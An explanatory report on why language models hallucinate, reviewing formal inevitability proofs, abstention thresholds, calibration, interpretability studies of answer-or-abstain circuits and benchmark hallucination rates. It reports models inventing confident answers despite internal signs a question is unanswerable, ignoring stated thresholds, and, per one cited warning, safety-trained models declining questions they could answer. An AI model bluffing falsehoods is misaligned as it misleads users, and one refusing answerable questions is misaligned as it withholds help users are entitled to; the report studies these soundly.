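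Some errors would remain however answers were scored. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a mostly sympathetic review, points out that a model cannot abstain when it does not detect that it lacks the answer. Its example alters a well-known riddle in which a surgeon refuses to operate on a boy because "he is my son". In the original, the boy's father has died in an accident and the surgeon is his mother. In the altered version the mother has died, so the surgeon is the father, but some models answer that the surgeon is the boy's other mother. A penalty for wrong answers would not prevent this error if the model had, with high confidence, mistaken the altered riddle for the original.

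## Whether hallucination is inevitable

Better scoring could make models abstain more often, but some researchers argue that nothing can eliminate hallucination. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) presented a mathematical proof and concluded that it applies to all real language models. OpenAI's post calls inevitability a misconception, because "language models can abstain when uncertain". The disagreement is largely about what counts as failure. In the proof, a model fails if it ever gives anything other than the one correct output, whereas OpenAI does not count admitting ignorance as hallucination. Other arguments for inevitability use different standards, but most count abstaining as a failure or do not consider it.

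### The diagonal argument

Xu and colleagues imagine a "formal world" in which every possible input has exactly one correct output, given by a function f. The training examples are inputs paired with their correct outputs. A model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one input wrong. The researchers ask whether any training procedure could produce an error-free model for every possible f.

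Their proof that none can uses the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. The proof begins with a numbered list of models, with a separate entry for every stage of each model's training: untrained, trained on one example, trained on two, and so on. A second list numbers all possible questions. The table shows how the lists might begin if every answer were a whole number.

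| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 1 | 4 | **2** | 9 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 7 | **3** |
| Correct answer | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The correct answer to each question is the bold number on the diagonal plus 1. Model 0 is therefore wrong about Question 0, Model 1 about Question 1, and so on. Model 2 is right about Question 0, but the proof needs only one error from each model. More training does not help, because the better-trained version has its own row and its own error.

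With a small change, each model makes infinitely many errors. The correct answer to each question is now one more than the largest answer given by any model up to that point in the list, so the correct answers above become 5, 8 and 10. Model 0 is wrong about every question, Model 1 about every question from Question 1 onwards, and Model 2 about every question from Question 2 onwards.

The argument works for any collection of models that a computer program can list. One such collection, which includes all current language models, contains every model whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. For any single model, the same method gives a world in which that model errs. Xu and colleagues conclude that a model cannot eliminate its own hallucinations by checking its work or reasoning step by step.

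The weakness is that the proof starts with a list of models and then defines the correct answers to contradict them, whereas the chemical symbol for gold does not depend on what any model says. The function f that gives the correct answers is also computable, so some program outside the list gets every answer right. The theorem shows that every model would be wrong in some possible world, which does not imply that every model is wrong in ours.

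Xu and colleagues try to close this gap with real tasks that exceed a model's computing power. One such task is listing every string of n characters that can be made from two given letters. For n = 50 there are about a million billion strings, and no model with the limits described above could complete the list for every n. But a model that replied that the list was too long would have said nothing false, so it would be hallucinating only under a definition that allows a single correct output.

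The paper treats abstention inconsistently. Its definition counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever f gives a different output, but in the discussion Xu and colleagues write that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They add that once a model answers a question outside its training data, the answer is wrong in some formal world, which means only that it could have been wrong. They also say that their theorem about individual models does not apply to models that use outside knowledge, such as a database or a search engine.

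Other writers who use the result tend to omit these limits. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls hallucination "an innate limitation rooted in the very nature of computability". It concludes that developers should reduce and manage hallucination instead of trying to eliminate it. That advice may be sensible, but the diagonal argument gives little reason for it, because the argument does not show how often a model will be wrong.

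### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it by describing a single world in which every computable model errs on infinitely many inputs. They also prove that, with enough good training data, the probability of an error can still be made arbitrarily close to zero.

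The two results are compatible because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny total probability. Suppose users ask about the number 1 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time, 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong about every number above 20, but no others, makes errors on infinitely many inputs, yet it answers fewer than one in a million questions incorrectly.

The proof uses a simple program that the researchers call a rote memoriser. It stores every question in its training data with an acceptable answer, repeats that answer if the question comes up again, and otherwise returns a blank. Even if every blank counts as a hallucination, the program fails only on questions that are not in its training data. Its error rate is therefore at most the missing mass, which approaches zero as the training data includes more questions from the same source.

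In the worst case, the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the questions. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters, even using only the 26 letters and a space. Suzuki and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this growth without assumptions about language or the facts. They do not recommend the rote memoriser, and they expect real models to need far less data because language has patterns.

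The reply shows that the diagonal argument does not explain the errors people actually see. The argument is compatible with an error rate of one in a trillion, so it cannot explain why a chatbot would give false answers to a fifth of its questions. The cause must lie in the data or in how the model learns and generates answers. But the reply does not show that developers could ever collect enough data, and it depends on the assumptions that every training answer is acceptable and that users' questions come from the same source as the training questions.

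Suzuki and colleagues set aside Kalai and Vempala's theorem because they think it concerns training data that differs from the real world. They misread the theorem, which assumes that the training text comes from the same source the model is trained to match. The results do not conflict. A finite text usually omits some facts, which forces a calibrated model to make errors, but a longer text from the same source should omit a smaller share.

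### Validity against breadth

Another group of theorems concerns learners that receive only valid examples, as a model does when pretrained on error-free text. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, imagine an adversary who reveals the strings of an unknown language one at a time. A "language" here can be any infinite set of strings, such as all the true statements of some kind. The learner starts with only a list of candidate languages, which includes the unknown one and may be infinitely long. It succeeds if, after some finite point, everything it generates is new and valid.

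Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that success is always possible, whereas earlier results showed that a learner often cannot work out which language it is seeing. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) adds that, for a finite list of candidate languages, the number of distinct examples their method needs depends only on the list.

Suppose the valid strings are either all the whole numbers from 1 upwards or all of them except one. The learner cannot tell whether a missing number is the exception or has not appeared yet. It can still become reliable by never generating the smallest number it has not seen. If the exception is 7, the numbers 1 to 6 will all appear eventually, and from then on the learner will avoid 7. If there is no exception, its output is always valid, but at every moment it is avoiding a number it could have safely generated.

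The general method has the same drawback. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes a learner that keeps a sequence of candidate languages that fit all the examples so far, each contained in the one before. The learner generates strings from the last candidate it has reached. Eventually the true language joins the sequence, and every later candidate contains only valid strings but may be much narrower than the true language.

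Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether a learner could avoid this loss of range. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved that it cannot for most collections of candidates. In these cases, a model with breadth, meaning one that can generate every valid string it has not already seen, must also generate some invalid strings. The result covers a large class of models, including those that predict the next word.

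In the whole-number example, an adversary can withhold the number 1 until the learner stops generating it, which it must do in case 1 is the exception. The adversary then reveals 1, withholds another number, and repeats this forever. Every number eventually appears, so there was never an exception, yet the learner keeps excluding valid numbers.

This standard is far stricter than users need. A model fails if it has any chance of generating an invalid string, and it lacks breadth if it leaves out even one valid string. Kalavasis and colleagues point out that a model that outputs only "I am a language model" never hallucinates. Their setting has no questions, so a model cannot abstain from answering, but it can avoid errors by generating a narrower range of strings.

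The result also assumes that the learner sees no negative examples, which are strings labelled as invalid. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a learner that also sees these can achieve both validity and breadth for any list of candidates. In the whole-number example, the learner would eventually see the exception labelled as invalid. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback in post-training could serve as negative examples, so their impossibility theorem supports stronger conclusions about pretraining than about finished assistants.

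### An unpredictable world

Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, also argues that hallucination is inevitable but rejects the diagonal argument. Xu objects that the argument needs infinitely many inputs, whereas real models have a maximum input length, and that "I don't know" should not count as simply a wrong answer.

Bowen Xu distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. In false memorisation, a model contradicts facts in its training data, which developers can in principle correct. In false generalisation, it wrongly extends what it has learned to a new case. Bowen Xu considers false generalisation inevitable in an "open world", where tasks are unlimited and the future may not resemble the past. The paper uses Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that is fed every day and expects to be fed again on the day it is slaughtered. A second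 model trained to catch hallucinations would not solve the problem, because it would also have to generalise to new cases.

The turkey's fate shows that experience cannot guarantee a correct prediction, but not how often predictions will fail or that a model must make them. Bowen Xu accepts that models could avoid many supposedly inevitable errors by saying "I don't know", but objects that a machine limited to what it had memorised would be no better than a traditional database search. For instance, a system that knows that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2.

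This is a poor example, because the answer follows with certainty from the information the system has. A model could give it and still abstain whenever it would have to guess. The objection is much stronger for weather forecasts and medical diagnoses, where useful answers often go beyond what anyone can be sure of.

### Competition inside a model

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, considers how a model puts together a single answer. The paper treats parts of the network as holding partial knowledge and competing to shape the answer, rather like bidders in an auction. Ideally, the process would have four properties:

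- It reports the parts' knowledge truthfully.
- It does not create more confidence than that knowledge supports.
- It keeps every relevant part contributing.
- It gives the best answer that the available knowledge allows.

Karpowicz proves that no way of combining the parts can have all four properties when the parts contest a fact that they all hold. The conflict between the properties disappears when the parts do not compete in this way. A second theorem treats the parts as forecasters that give probabilities for the next word, and the conflict arises when they give different probabilities to the word that comes next.

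When a model averages its parts' forecasts, its loss can be lower than the average of the parts' losses. Suppose one part gives the actual next word a probability of 90% and another gives it 40%. Using natural logarithms, the average of their losses is 0.51. The averaged forecast gives the word a probability of 65%, for a loss of 0.43. If both parts had given it 65%, there would be no gap between the two losses.

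A third theorem shows a similar gap in a transformer's calculations, even when the parts agree. But the result depends on a particular way of dividing credit between the parts, and Karpowicz notes that with other ways of dividing it, the gap again arises only under certain conditions.

None of these theorems proves that the answer is false. Karpowicz defines hallucination as excess confidence and says that a correct answer can have it too. In the calculation above, combining the forecasts even improved the score.

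Karpowicz's example shows how an honest answer can fall short of this ideal. A model knows that two countries held talks and that one of them wanted a trade agreement, but it does not know the outcome. If it says only that it has no information about the outcome, it fails to use what it knows. It could instead say that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement but that it does not know how the talks ended. This answer is truthful, uses the model's knowledge and contains no hallucination on the usual definition, but Karpowicz objects that users may find it unsatisfying.

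### What each argument assumes

The table compares these results with the lower bound for base models.

| Source | Main assumption | Treatment of abstention | What the argument supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues | A calibrated model cannot learn some of the facts | Valid | A minimum error rate |
| Xu and colleagues | The correct outputs could follow any computable rule | An error, unless it is the one correct output | Errors in some possible world |
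| Suzuki and colleagues | There is enough correct data from the same source as the questions | May count as an error | An error rate as close to zero as desired |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | The model sees only valid examples and must cover everything valid | Not included | Some invalid output or some loss of range |
| Bowen Xu | The future may differ from the past | Allowed, but too costly as a general cure | No guarantee against false generalisation |
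| Karpowicz | Parts of the model compete or disagree | A failure if it leaves out relevant knowledge | Excess confidence, even in some true answers |

Only the first row gives a minimum rate of false answers, and that minimum applies to calibrated models. An assistant that has learned to abstain does not have to be calibrated in this sense.

### A program that never hallucinates

OpenAI's preprint gives a counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. It describes a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. The program looks up answers it has stored, such as the chemical symbol for gold, works out sums such as 3 + 8, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct and the calculator works, the program never states a falsehood.

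The program does not violate the lower bound, because it is badly calibrated. Its calibration error, δ, is large enough to reduce the minimum error rate to zero, as it is for a model that only repeats its training text.

This program is almost the same as the rote memoriser of Suzuki and colleagues. Both give only the answers they have stored. If a blank or an "I don't know" counts as a failure, such a program approaches perfection only as its stored answers come to cover nearly everything users ask. If abstaining is acceptable, it is perfect even with a single stored answer.

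The counterexample refutes the claim that every possible language model must hallucinate. It does not show that a useful assistant can avoid hallucinating, because the program could not summarise a report, suggest a diagnosis, or answer a question that isn't in its database. Making the program more useful would also give it more ways to be wrong. Even to recognise a familiar question in new words, it would have to interpret the question, and it might then match it to the wrong entry.

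According to OpenAI's post, accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have answers that a model can't find, such as a person's unlisted birthday. A model can still avoid answering those questions falsely.

### Abstention makes the error rate a choice

OpenAI's claim that models can avoid hallucination by abstaining "when uncertain" does not specify how uncertain a model must be before it abstains. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated, so that it is right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. If it answers only when it is at least 90% confident, up to 10% of its answers can still be wrong, though the share is lower if its confidence is often above 90%.

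The effect of a threshold depends on the questions. Suppose users ask this model 1,000 questions. Its confidence in its best answer is 99% for 500 of them, 90% for 200, 60% for another 200, and 20% for the last 100. The table shows the results we should expect on average.

| Model answers when | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 815 | 185 | 0 | 18.5% |
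| At least 50% sure | 795 | 105 | 100 | 11.7% |
| At least 90% sure | 675 | 25 | 300 | 3.6% |
| At least 95% sure | 495 | 5 | 500 | 1.0% |
| Completely sure | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | – |

Abstaining on the 100 hardest questions is worthwhile because it avoids 80 false answers and loses only 20 correct ones. Raising the confidence threshold from 90% to 95% is much less favorable, since it avoids another 20 false answers but loses 180 correct ones. Removing the last five errors would mean losing all 495 remaining correct answers, because the model's confidence never reaches 100%.

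The right confidence threshold for answering depends on how much harm an error could do. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented meaning for an acronym with a false claim about how much weight an elevator can carry. Someone trying to work out what an acronym means might welcome an answer that is only 60% likely to be right, but nobody should rely on such an answer when loading an elevator.

Hallucination is therefore inevitable only in the sense that a system that keeps answering questions when it might be wrong will almost certainly give a false answer eventually. A perfectly calibrated system that was 99.9% sure of each answer would give, on average, about 1,000 false answers per million. Developers can lower that rate by improving the model's knowledge or making it abstain more often, and none of these theorems sets a minimum rate above zero for an assistant that is free to abstain.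 However, developers can use a confidence threshold to choose the rate only if the model's confidence is a reliable guide to whether it is right.

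## How a model can tell when it does not know

Abstaining prevents hallucination only if a model declines the questions it would get wrong. In its post, OpenAI disputes the common belief that only larger models are intelligent enough to do this. Its example is a question in Māori, the language of New Zealand's indigenous people. A small model that knows no Māori can simply reply "I don't know", whereas a model that knows some Māori has to judge how likely its answer is to be right.

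The example shows that the belief is not true in general, because declining every question in an unfamiliar language takes little ability. It is less informative about ordinary use, because even a small model knows a little about most subjects and so will usually resemble the model that knows some Māori.

### Two meanings of "calibrated"

The post adds that being "calibrated" takes much less computation than being accurate. This is compatible with OpenAI's preprint of the day before, which argues that a model that never errs must be badly calibrated, because the two use the word in different senses. The preprint is about distribution calibration, the match between a model and its training text that δ measures. To recognise its limits, a model needs confidence calibration, which means that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.

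A model can have confidence calibration without distribution calibration, as the example of unseen birthdays shows. A base model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has a confidence of 1/365 in each date and is right once in 365 times, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated. It also gives a date as often as its training text does. Suppose that post-training then puts the model's calibrated confidence to good use by teaching it to abstain whenever that confidence is below 50%. Its confidence in each date is still accurate, but it has lost its distribution calibration because it now abstains where the people who wrote the text gave dates.

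### Is calibration easier than accuracy?

OpenAI's post cites the paper for its claim that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy, but the preprint contains no general proof of this. The closest it comes is the example of the encrypted message. A model that picks one of 10,000 possible messages at random has a δ of zero and needs almost no computation, while finding the right message would mean breaking the cipher. The random model's confidence is calibrated too, since it gives each message a probability of 0.01% and is right 0.01% of the time. If the cipher is secure, calibration therefore takes far less computation than accuracy for this problem. The example does not show that calibration takes little computation when a model can partly answer a question, which is the harder case in the Māori example.

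Calibration can also take little computation but be useless. Suppose two models each answer 300 of 1,000 questions correctly. The first gives every answer a confidence of 30%. The second gives 90% to 250 answers, of which 225 are right, and 10% to the other 750, of which 75 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated. If a user tells them to answer only when they are at least 50% sure, the first model abstains on every question, while the second gives 225 right answers and 25 wrong ones. The second model does better because it can separate its right answers from its wrong ones, and OpenAI offers no evidence that this ability takes little computation.

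Nakkiran and colleagues give a better argument for OpenAI's claim, because their condition for calibration is that a base model can predict its own answers, not that it knows the correct ones. Suppose a model is about to answer "Paris" with a probability of 70%, but such answers are right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability would reduce the model's loss, so pretraining should teach it to do so, provided the model can anticipate the 70% before it writes the first word. The researchers proved one of the argument's three steps and have weaker results for the other two.

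Base models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, were well calibrated in their experiments, so a model does not have to be large to be well calibrated. The researchers measured confidence by asking each question many times and calculating the share of answers with the most common meaning. But a user who receives a single answer never sees that share, and a base model that is only 30% confident will usually answer anyway.

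### Acting on confidence

OpenAI's preprint proposes a standard called behavioural calibration, which concerns how a model acts on its confidence. A test states a correctness threshold, the probability of being right above which answering scores better than abstaining. A behaviourally calibrated model answers when its probability of being right is above the threshold and abstains when it is below, whatever the threshold. If it is 60% sure of a birthday, it should give the date at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 75%. The model never has to state a number, which avoids unnatural replies such as "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

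To audit behavioural calibration, a tester can ask the same questions at several thresholds and compare the accuracy and error rates. As the threshold rises, the model should answer fewer questions, and it should never answer a question it declined at a lower threshold. Its accuracy on the questions it answers should be at least as high as the threshold. A model that abstains on everything would pass all these checks, so passing them is not enough.

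*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes a similar audit of 12 versions of four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain more, but their average abstention rate fell by 5.5 percentage points. The models also made inconsistent choices on an average of 13.5% of the questions, and on 40% for the worst version. For example, a model might decline a question at one threshold but answer it at a higher one.

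Moon then added a line telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". At a threshold of 75%, this raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The rate depended heavily on the wording and hardly on the threshold, so a high abstention rate is not evidence of behavioural calibration.

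One possible explanation is that the models could not estimate their chances of being right. To test this, Moon showed them a proposed answer and told them how likely it was to be correct, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to decide whether to give their own answers, with the extra line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention rate by only about 3 percentage points.

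A separate program made better use of the small models' confidence. It relied on a method from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), in which a model estimates the probability that its own answer is correct. Moon adjusted these probabilities to match how often the answers were right, and the program gave only the answers that scored above the threshold. With a 50% threshold, it answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right. With the extra line, the models themselves answered only 7% of the questions, though they got 82% of those right.

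Moon attributes the program's higher score mainly to answering more questions rather than to better choosing which ones to answer. The adjustment was also unreliable on new material. When Moon fitted it to one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the program scored worse at a 75% threshold than a model that always abstained.

Leading models follow thresholds better, but still poorly. Moon notes that the four models in the Nature experiment abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than they would have by abstaining on every question.

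### What size changes

Larger models know more facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on facts at seven levels of obscurity. Each tenfold increase in size raised accuracy by a similar number of percentage points. Newer models knew no more of these facts than older models of the same size. A model has to store a fact such as the year a university was founded because it cannot work out the year from other facts, and earlier research estimates that models can store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

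Larger models are not consistently more willing to abstain. When Moon stated a threshold of 50% without the extra line, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model abstained on 5% of the questions and the 32-billion-parameter model on 40%. The order was reversed in the newer OLMo 3 family, where the 7-billion-parameter model abstained on 80% and a 32-billion-parameter model on 66%.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, asked 36 models 6,000 difficult questions from fields such as law, health and software. They told the models that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. They defined the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only partly. Among open models, accuracy rose with size, but the hallucination rate did not consistently fall. Nvidia's 9-billion-parameter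 Nemotron Nano beat some larger models on a score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 39% | 81% | 49% |

The last column follows from the other two. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored less than half as high as GPT-5 on this measure of knowledge, but it also gave fewer than half as many wrong answers. The companies do not publish these models' sizes, but Haiku is much cheaper to run than GPT-5.

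These results show that a model with little knowledge can avoid many errors, but they don't show that it can judge its own answers well, since a model that declines nearly everything also has a low error rate. Li warns that models with heavy safety training can decline tens of percentage points' worth of questions they could have answered, so some low hallucination rates may reflect indiscriminate caution.

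Size does seem to help with the harder task of telling right answers from wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models were better at judging their own answers. Moon's newer results also suggest this, since in three model families the larger model responded more to the threshold when told the probability of being right. OpenAI is correct that avoiding hallucination does not require a large model, but a larger model may withhold fewer correct answers in doing so.

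### Circuits for answering and declining

Researchers have begun to trace what determines whether a model answers. In 2025 a team at Anthropic described a circuit, meaning a group of components that work together, in one of the company's Claude models. By default, the circuit leads the model to reply that it cannot answer. When the model recognises a name, other components switch the circuit off. Sometimes this happens even though the model lacks the fact that the user wants, and the model may then invent an answer.

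Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the components behind the decision to answer or abstain in ten post-trained models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They mixed answerable questions with three kinds of unanswerable ones. Some had no definite answer, some asked about a passage that did not contain the answer, and some required several documents, one of which was missing.

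Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible word a score. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score for any word that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score for any word that would begin an abstention. If this margin is positive, the model is leaning towards answering. The sign of the margin matched whether the models went on to answer or abstain 97.6% of the time. Unanswerable questions tended to have lower margins than answerable ones, so the models were sensitive to the difference between them, but 27% of unanswerable questions still had a positive margin.

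The margin is approximately a sum of contributions from the model's components. The researchers gave each component an adjustable gate that could reduce its output, and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued training twice, once pushing all the gates to open and once pushing them to close. If a gate resisted the push, they counted its component as part of the circuit. In the median model, the circuit contained 5.2% of the components.

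Contributions towards answering built up over roughly the first 80% of a model's layers, even when the model eventually abstained. Contributions towards abstaining came mostly in the later layers and were often too weak to stop the model from answering. When the researchers amplified the components that promote abstention by up to three times, the models answered 19.7% of unanswerable questions, down from 29.6%. But they also declined 41.5% of answerable questions, up from 32.0%.

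However, removing the components that supposedly promote answering made the models answer more often, not less. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components also help the model distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The experiment supports the claim that the components affect whether a model answers, but dividing them into components for answering and components for abstaining is probably too simple.

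The researchers also trained a small separate program to decide from the circuit's activity whether the model should answer. The share of correct decisions rose by 12.2 percentage points to 81.4%, and the models would have declined only 12.7% of answerable questions. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen answerable question scores higher than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

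| Model family and sizes, in billions of parameters | Smaller model's margin | Larger model's margin | Program reading the smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 (4 and 9) | 0.725 | 0.798 | 0.879 |
| Gemma 3 (4 and 12) | 0.722 | 0.854 | 0.807 |
| Llama 3 (3 and 8) | 0.689 | 0.784 | 0.807 |
| Ministral 3 (3 and 14) | 0.790 | 0.848 | 0.874 |
| Phi-4 (4 and 14) | 0.780 | 0.830 | 0.837 |

The larger model had the better margin in every family, which agrees with the 2022 finding. But in four of the five families, the program did better using the smaller model's activity than the larger model did using its margin. Small models therefore contain useful information about whether a question is answerable that they do not fully use. The program learned from labelled examples, so its success does not show that a small model could use this information unaided.

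The study is also limited to questions that nobody could answer from the information available. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether the same circuit handles questions that have a correct answer the model does not know, such as a stranger's birthday.

### Are models indifferent to truth?

The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in 2024 that the false statements of chatbots are "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense. A bullshitter does not need to keep track of the truth, as a liar must in order to hide it. On their view, a language model's purpose is to produce text that resembles human writing. They argue that because the same process produces its true and false statements, calling only the false ones "hallucinations" wrongly suggests that something has gone wrong.

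This describes base models well, since pretraining rewards predicting a popular myth just as it rewards predicting a correct date. Some evidence about post-trained models also supports the philosophers' view. The models in Nguyen and colleagues' study often answered even though their internal activity contained signs that the question was unanswerable. Moon's models hardly changed their behaviour when the consequences of an error became more serious. A person who had reason to doubt an answer and gave it anyway, whatever the stakes, would fit Frankfurt's description.

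The best evidence that language models are not indifferent to truth is that GPT-4o mainly declines questions it is likely to get wrong. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* compared several possible predictors of GPT-4o's abstentions, including its confidence, the difficulty of the question and the question's wording. Confidence, adjusted to reflect the chance of being right, had about ten times as strong an effect as any of the others. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

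A defender of the "bullshit" account could reply that a model's confidence in an answer doesn't show that it cares about the truth. A student who bluffs only when unlikely to be caught also considers the chance of being right, but does so to get a better mark. Training could have produced the same pattern in GPT-4o by rewarding answers that graders accepted. The reply has some force, because none of these experiments shows that a model values truth for its own sake.

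But this defence changes what "indifferent" means. A model may be indifferent in the sense that it has no desire to tell the truth, but that does not help predict which questions it will get wrong or whether training can reduce its errors. The evidence from GPT-4o counts strongly against the other sense, that the likely truth of an answer has no influence on whether a model gives it.

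## What lower hallucination rates in newer models show

When a company reports a lower hallucination rate for a new model, the figure alone does not show why the rate fell. The company may have taught the model to recognise what it does not know. The model may know more facts, look up more of them on the web, or decline more questions, including some it would have answered correctly. The test may also have become easier, which does not help users.

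A model can do well on a test because it saw the questions during training, but testers can check for this. Artificial Analysis, the company behind the AA-Omniscience test of difficult factual questions, publishes some of the questions and keeps the others private. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* compares how 86 models did on the two sets at the version's launch in October 2026. The average difference was 0.2 points on a scale from −100 to 100, and the models that scored high on one set also scored high on the other. High scores on this test are therefore unlikely to come from memorised questions.

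The new version also shows how much a score depends on the choice of questions. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy to be informative, and most models' scores fell, although the models had not changed. Adding easy questions would have raised the scores.

Developers' own results are harder to interpret, because the developer decides how to run a test and how much to disclose. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it noted that the scores were "the maximum at any effort". Effort is the amount of reasoning a model does before it answers, so users who choose a different setting may get worse results. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy also complained that the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, did not properly explain some of its evaluations, including OpenAI's internal hallucination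 benchmark.

### Three ways to calculate the rate

Testers use "hallucination rate" for at least three different shares. Each divides the number of wrong answers by something else:

- **All questions.** This is the error rate, and it shows how often someone who asks such questions will receive a false answer.
- **Questions answered.** This share shows how far a user can trust an answer once the model has given one.
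- **Questions not answered correctly.** This share shows how often a model that fails to give the right answer gives a wrong one instead of abstaining.

Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions. Its developer then teaches it the answers to 200 that it used to decline, and nothing else changes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 | 800 |
| Wrong | 100 | 100 |
| Abstained | 300 | 100 |
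| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions answered | 14.3% | 11.1% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 25% | 50% |

The model answers more questions correctly and gives exactly as many false answers as before. Its hallucination rate has stayed the same, fallen or doubled, depending on the denominator. The rate doubles when the denominator is the model's failures, because these no longer include the 200 questions it used to decline, not because it guesses more.

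Artificial Analysis uses the share of questions not answered correctly, which readers can convert into the error rate with a simple formula:

error rate = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

In the example, the calculation after the extra training is 20% × 50%, which gives 10%.

In late 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, running at its highest effort, had the highest accuracy of any model on AA-Omniscience, at 79%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67, so it was wrong on about 12% of all questions and about 13% of those it answered. But when it did not give the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one. It did so on about 57% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, though the published scores are rounded and the true figure could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

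A low rate on this measure can be equally misleading. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%. Judging by its name, LFM3-1.7B has 1.7 billion parameters, too few to store much of what the test covers, so it probably declines most questions. If it answered 5% of the questions correctly, a rate of 8% would mean that it answered 8% of the other 95% wrongly, or 7.6% of all questions. More than half of its answers would then be wrong.

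OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 86% on the same test, a figure readers can easily misread. As the blogger karozieminski explained, it did not mean that 86% of the model's answers were wrong. The model's accuracy was 57%, so it answered wrongly on 86% of the remaining 43%, or about 37% of all questions.

### Progress and reversals

On difficult factual questions, the best results have improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, all but three of the models it tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. GPT-5, for example, was wrong on about half of the questions. Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 67% and wrong on 24%. Version 5.2 was right on 79% and wrong on 12%, but it took a revised version of the test. The revision removed easy questions, so it is unlikely to explain the improvement.

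Developers have also reported progress on questions people ask in practice. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it compared two versions with their predecessors on prompts from ChatGPT users, with web browsing turned on. The table gives the results from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
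|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking, its successor | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main, its successor | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |

The last column helps show whether the newer models made fewer errors simply because their responses contained fewer claims. The average gpt-5-thinking response contained about 6% fewer correct claims than the average o3 response, but wrong claims fell from about 1.1 to 0.3 per response, so brevity explains little of the improvement. It may explain more of the improvement in gpt-5-main, whose responses contained 13% fewer correct claims than GPT-4o's, while wrong claims fell from about 1.0 to 0.6 per response.

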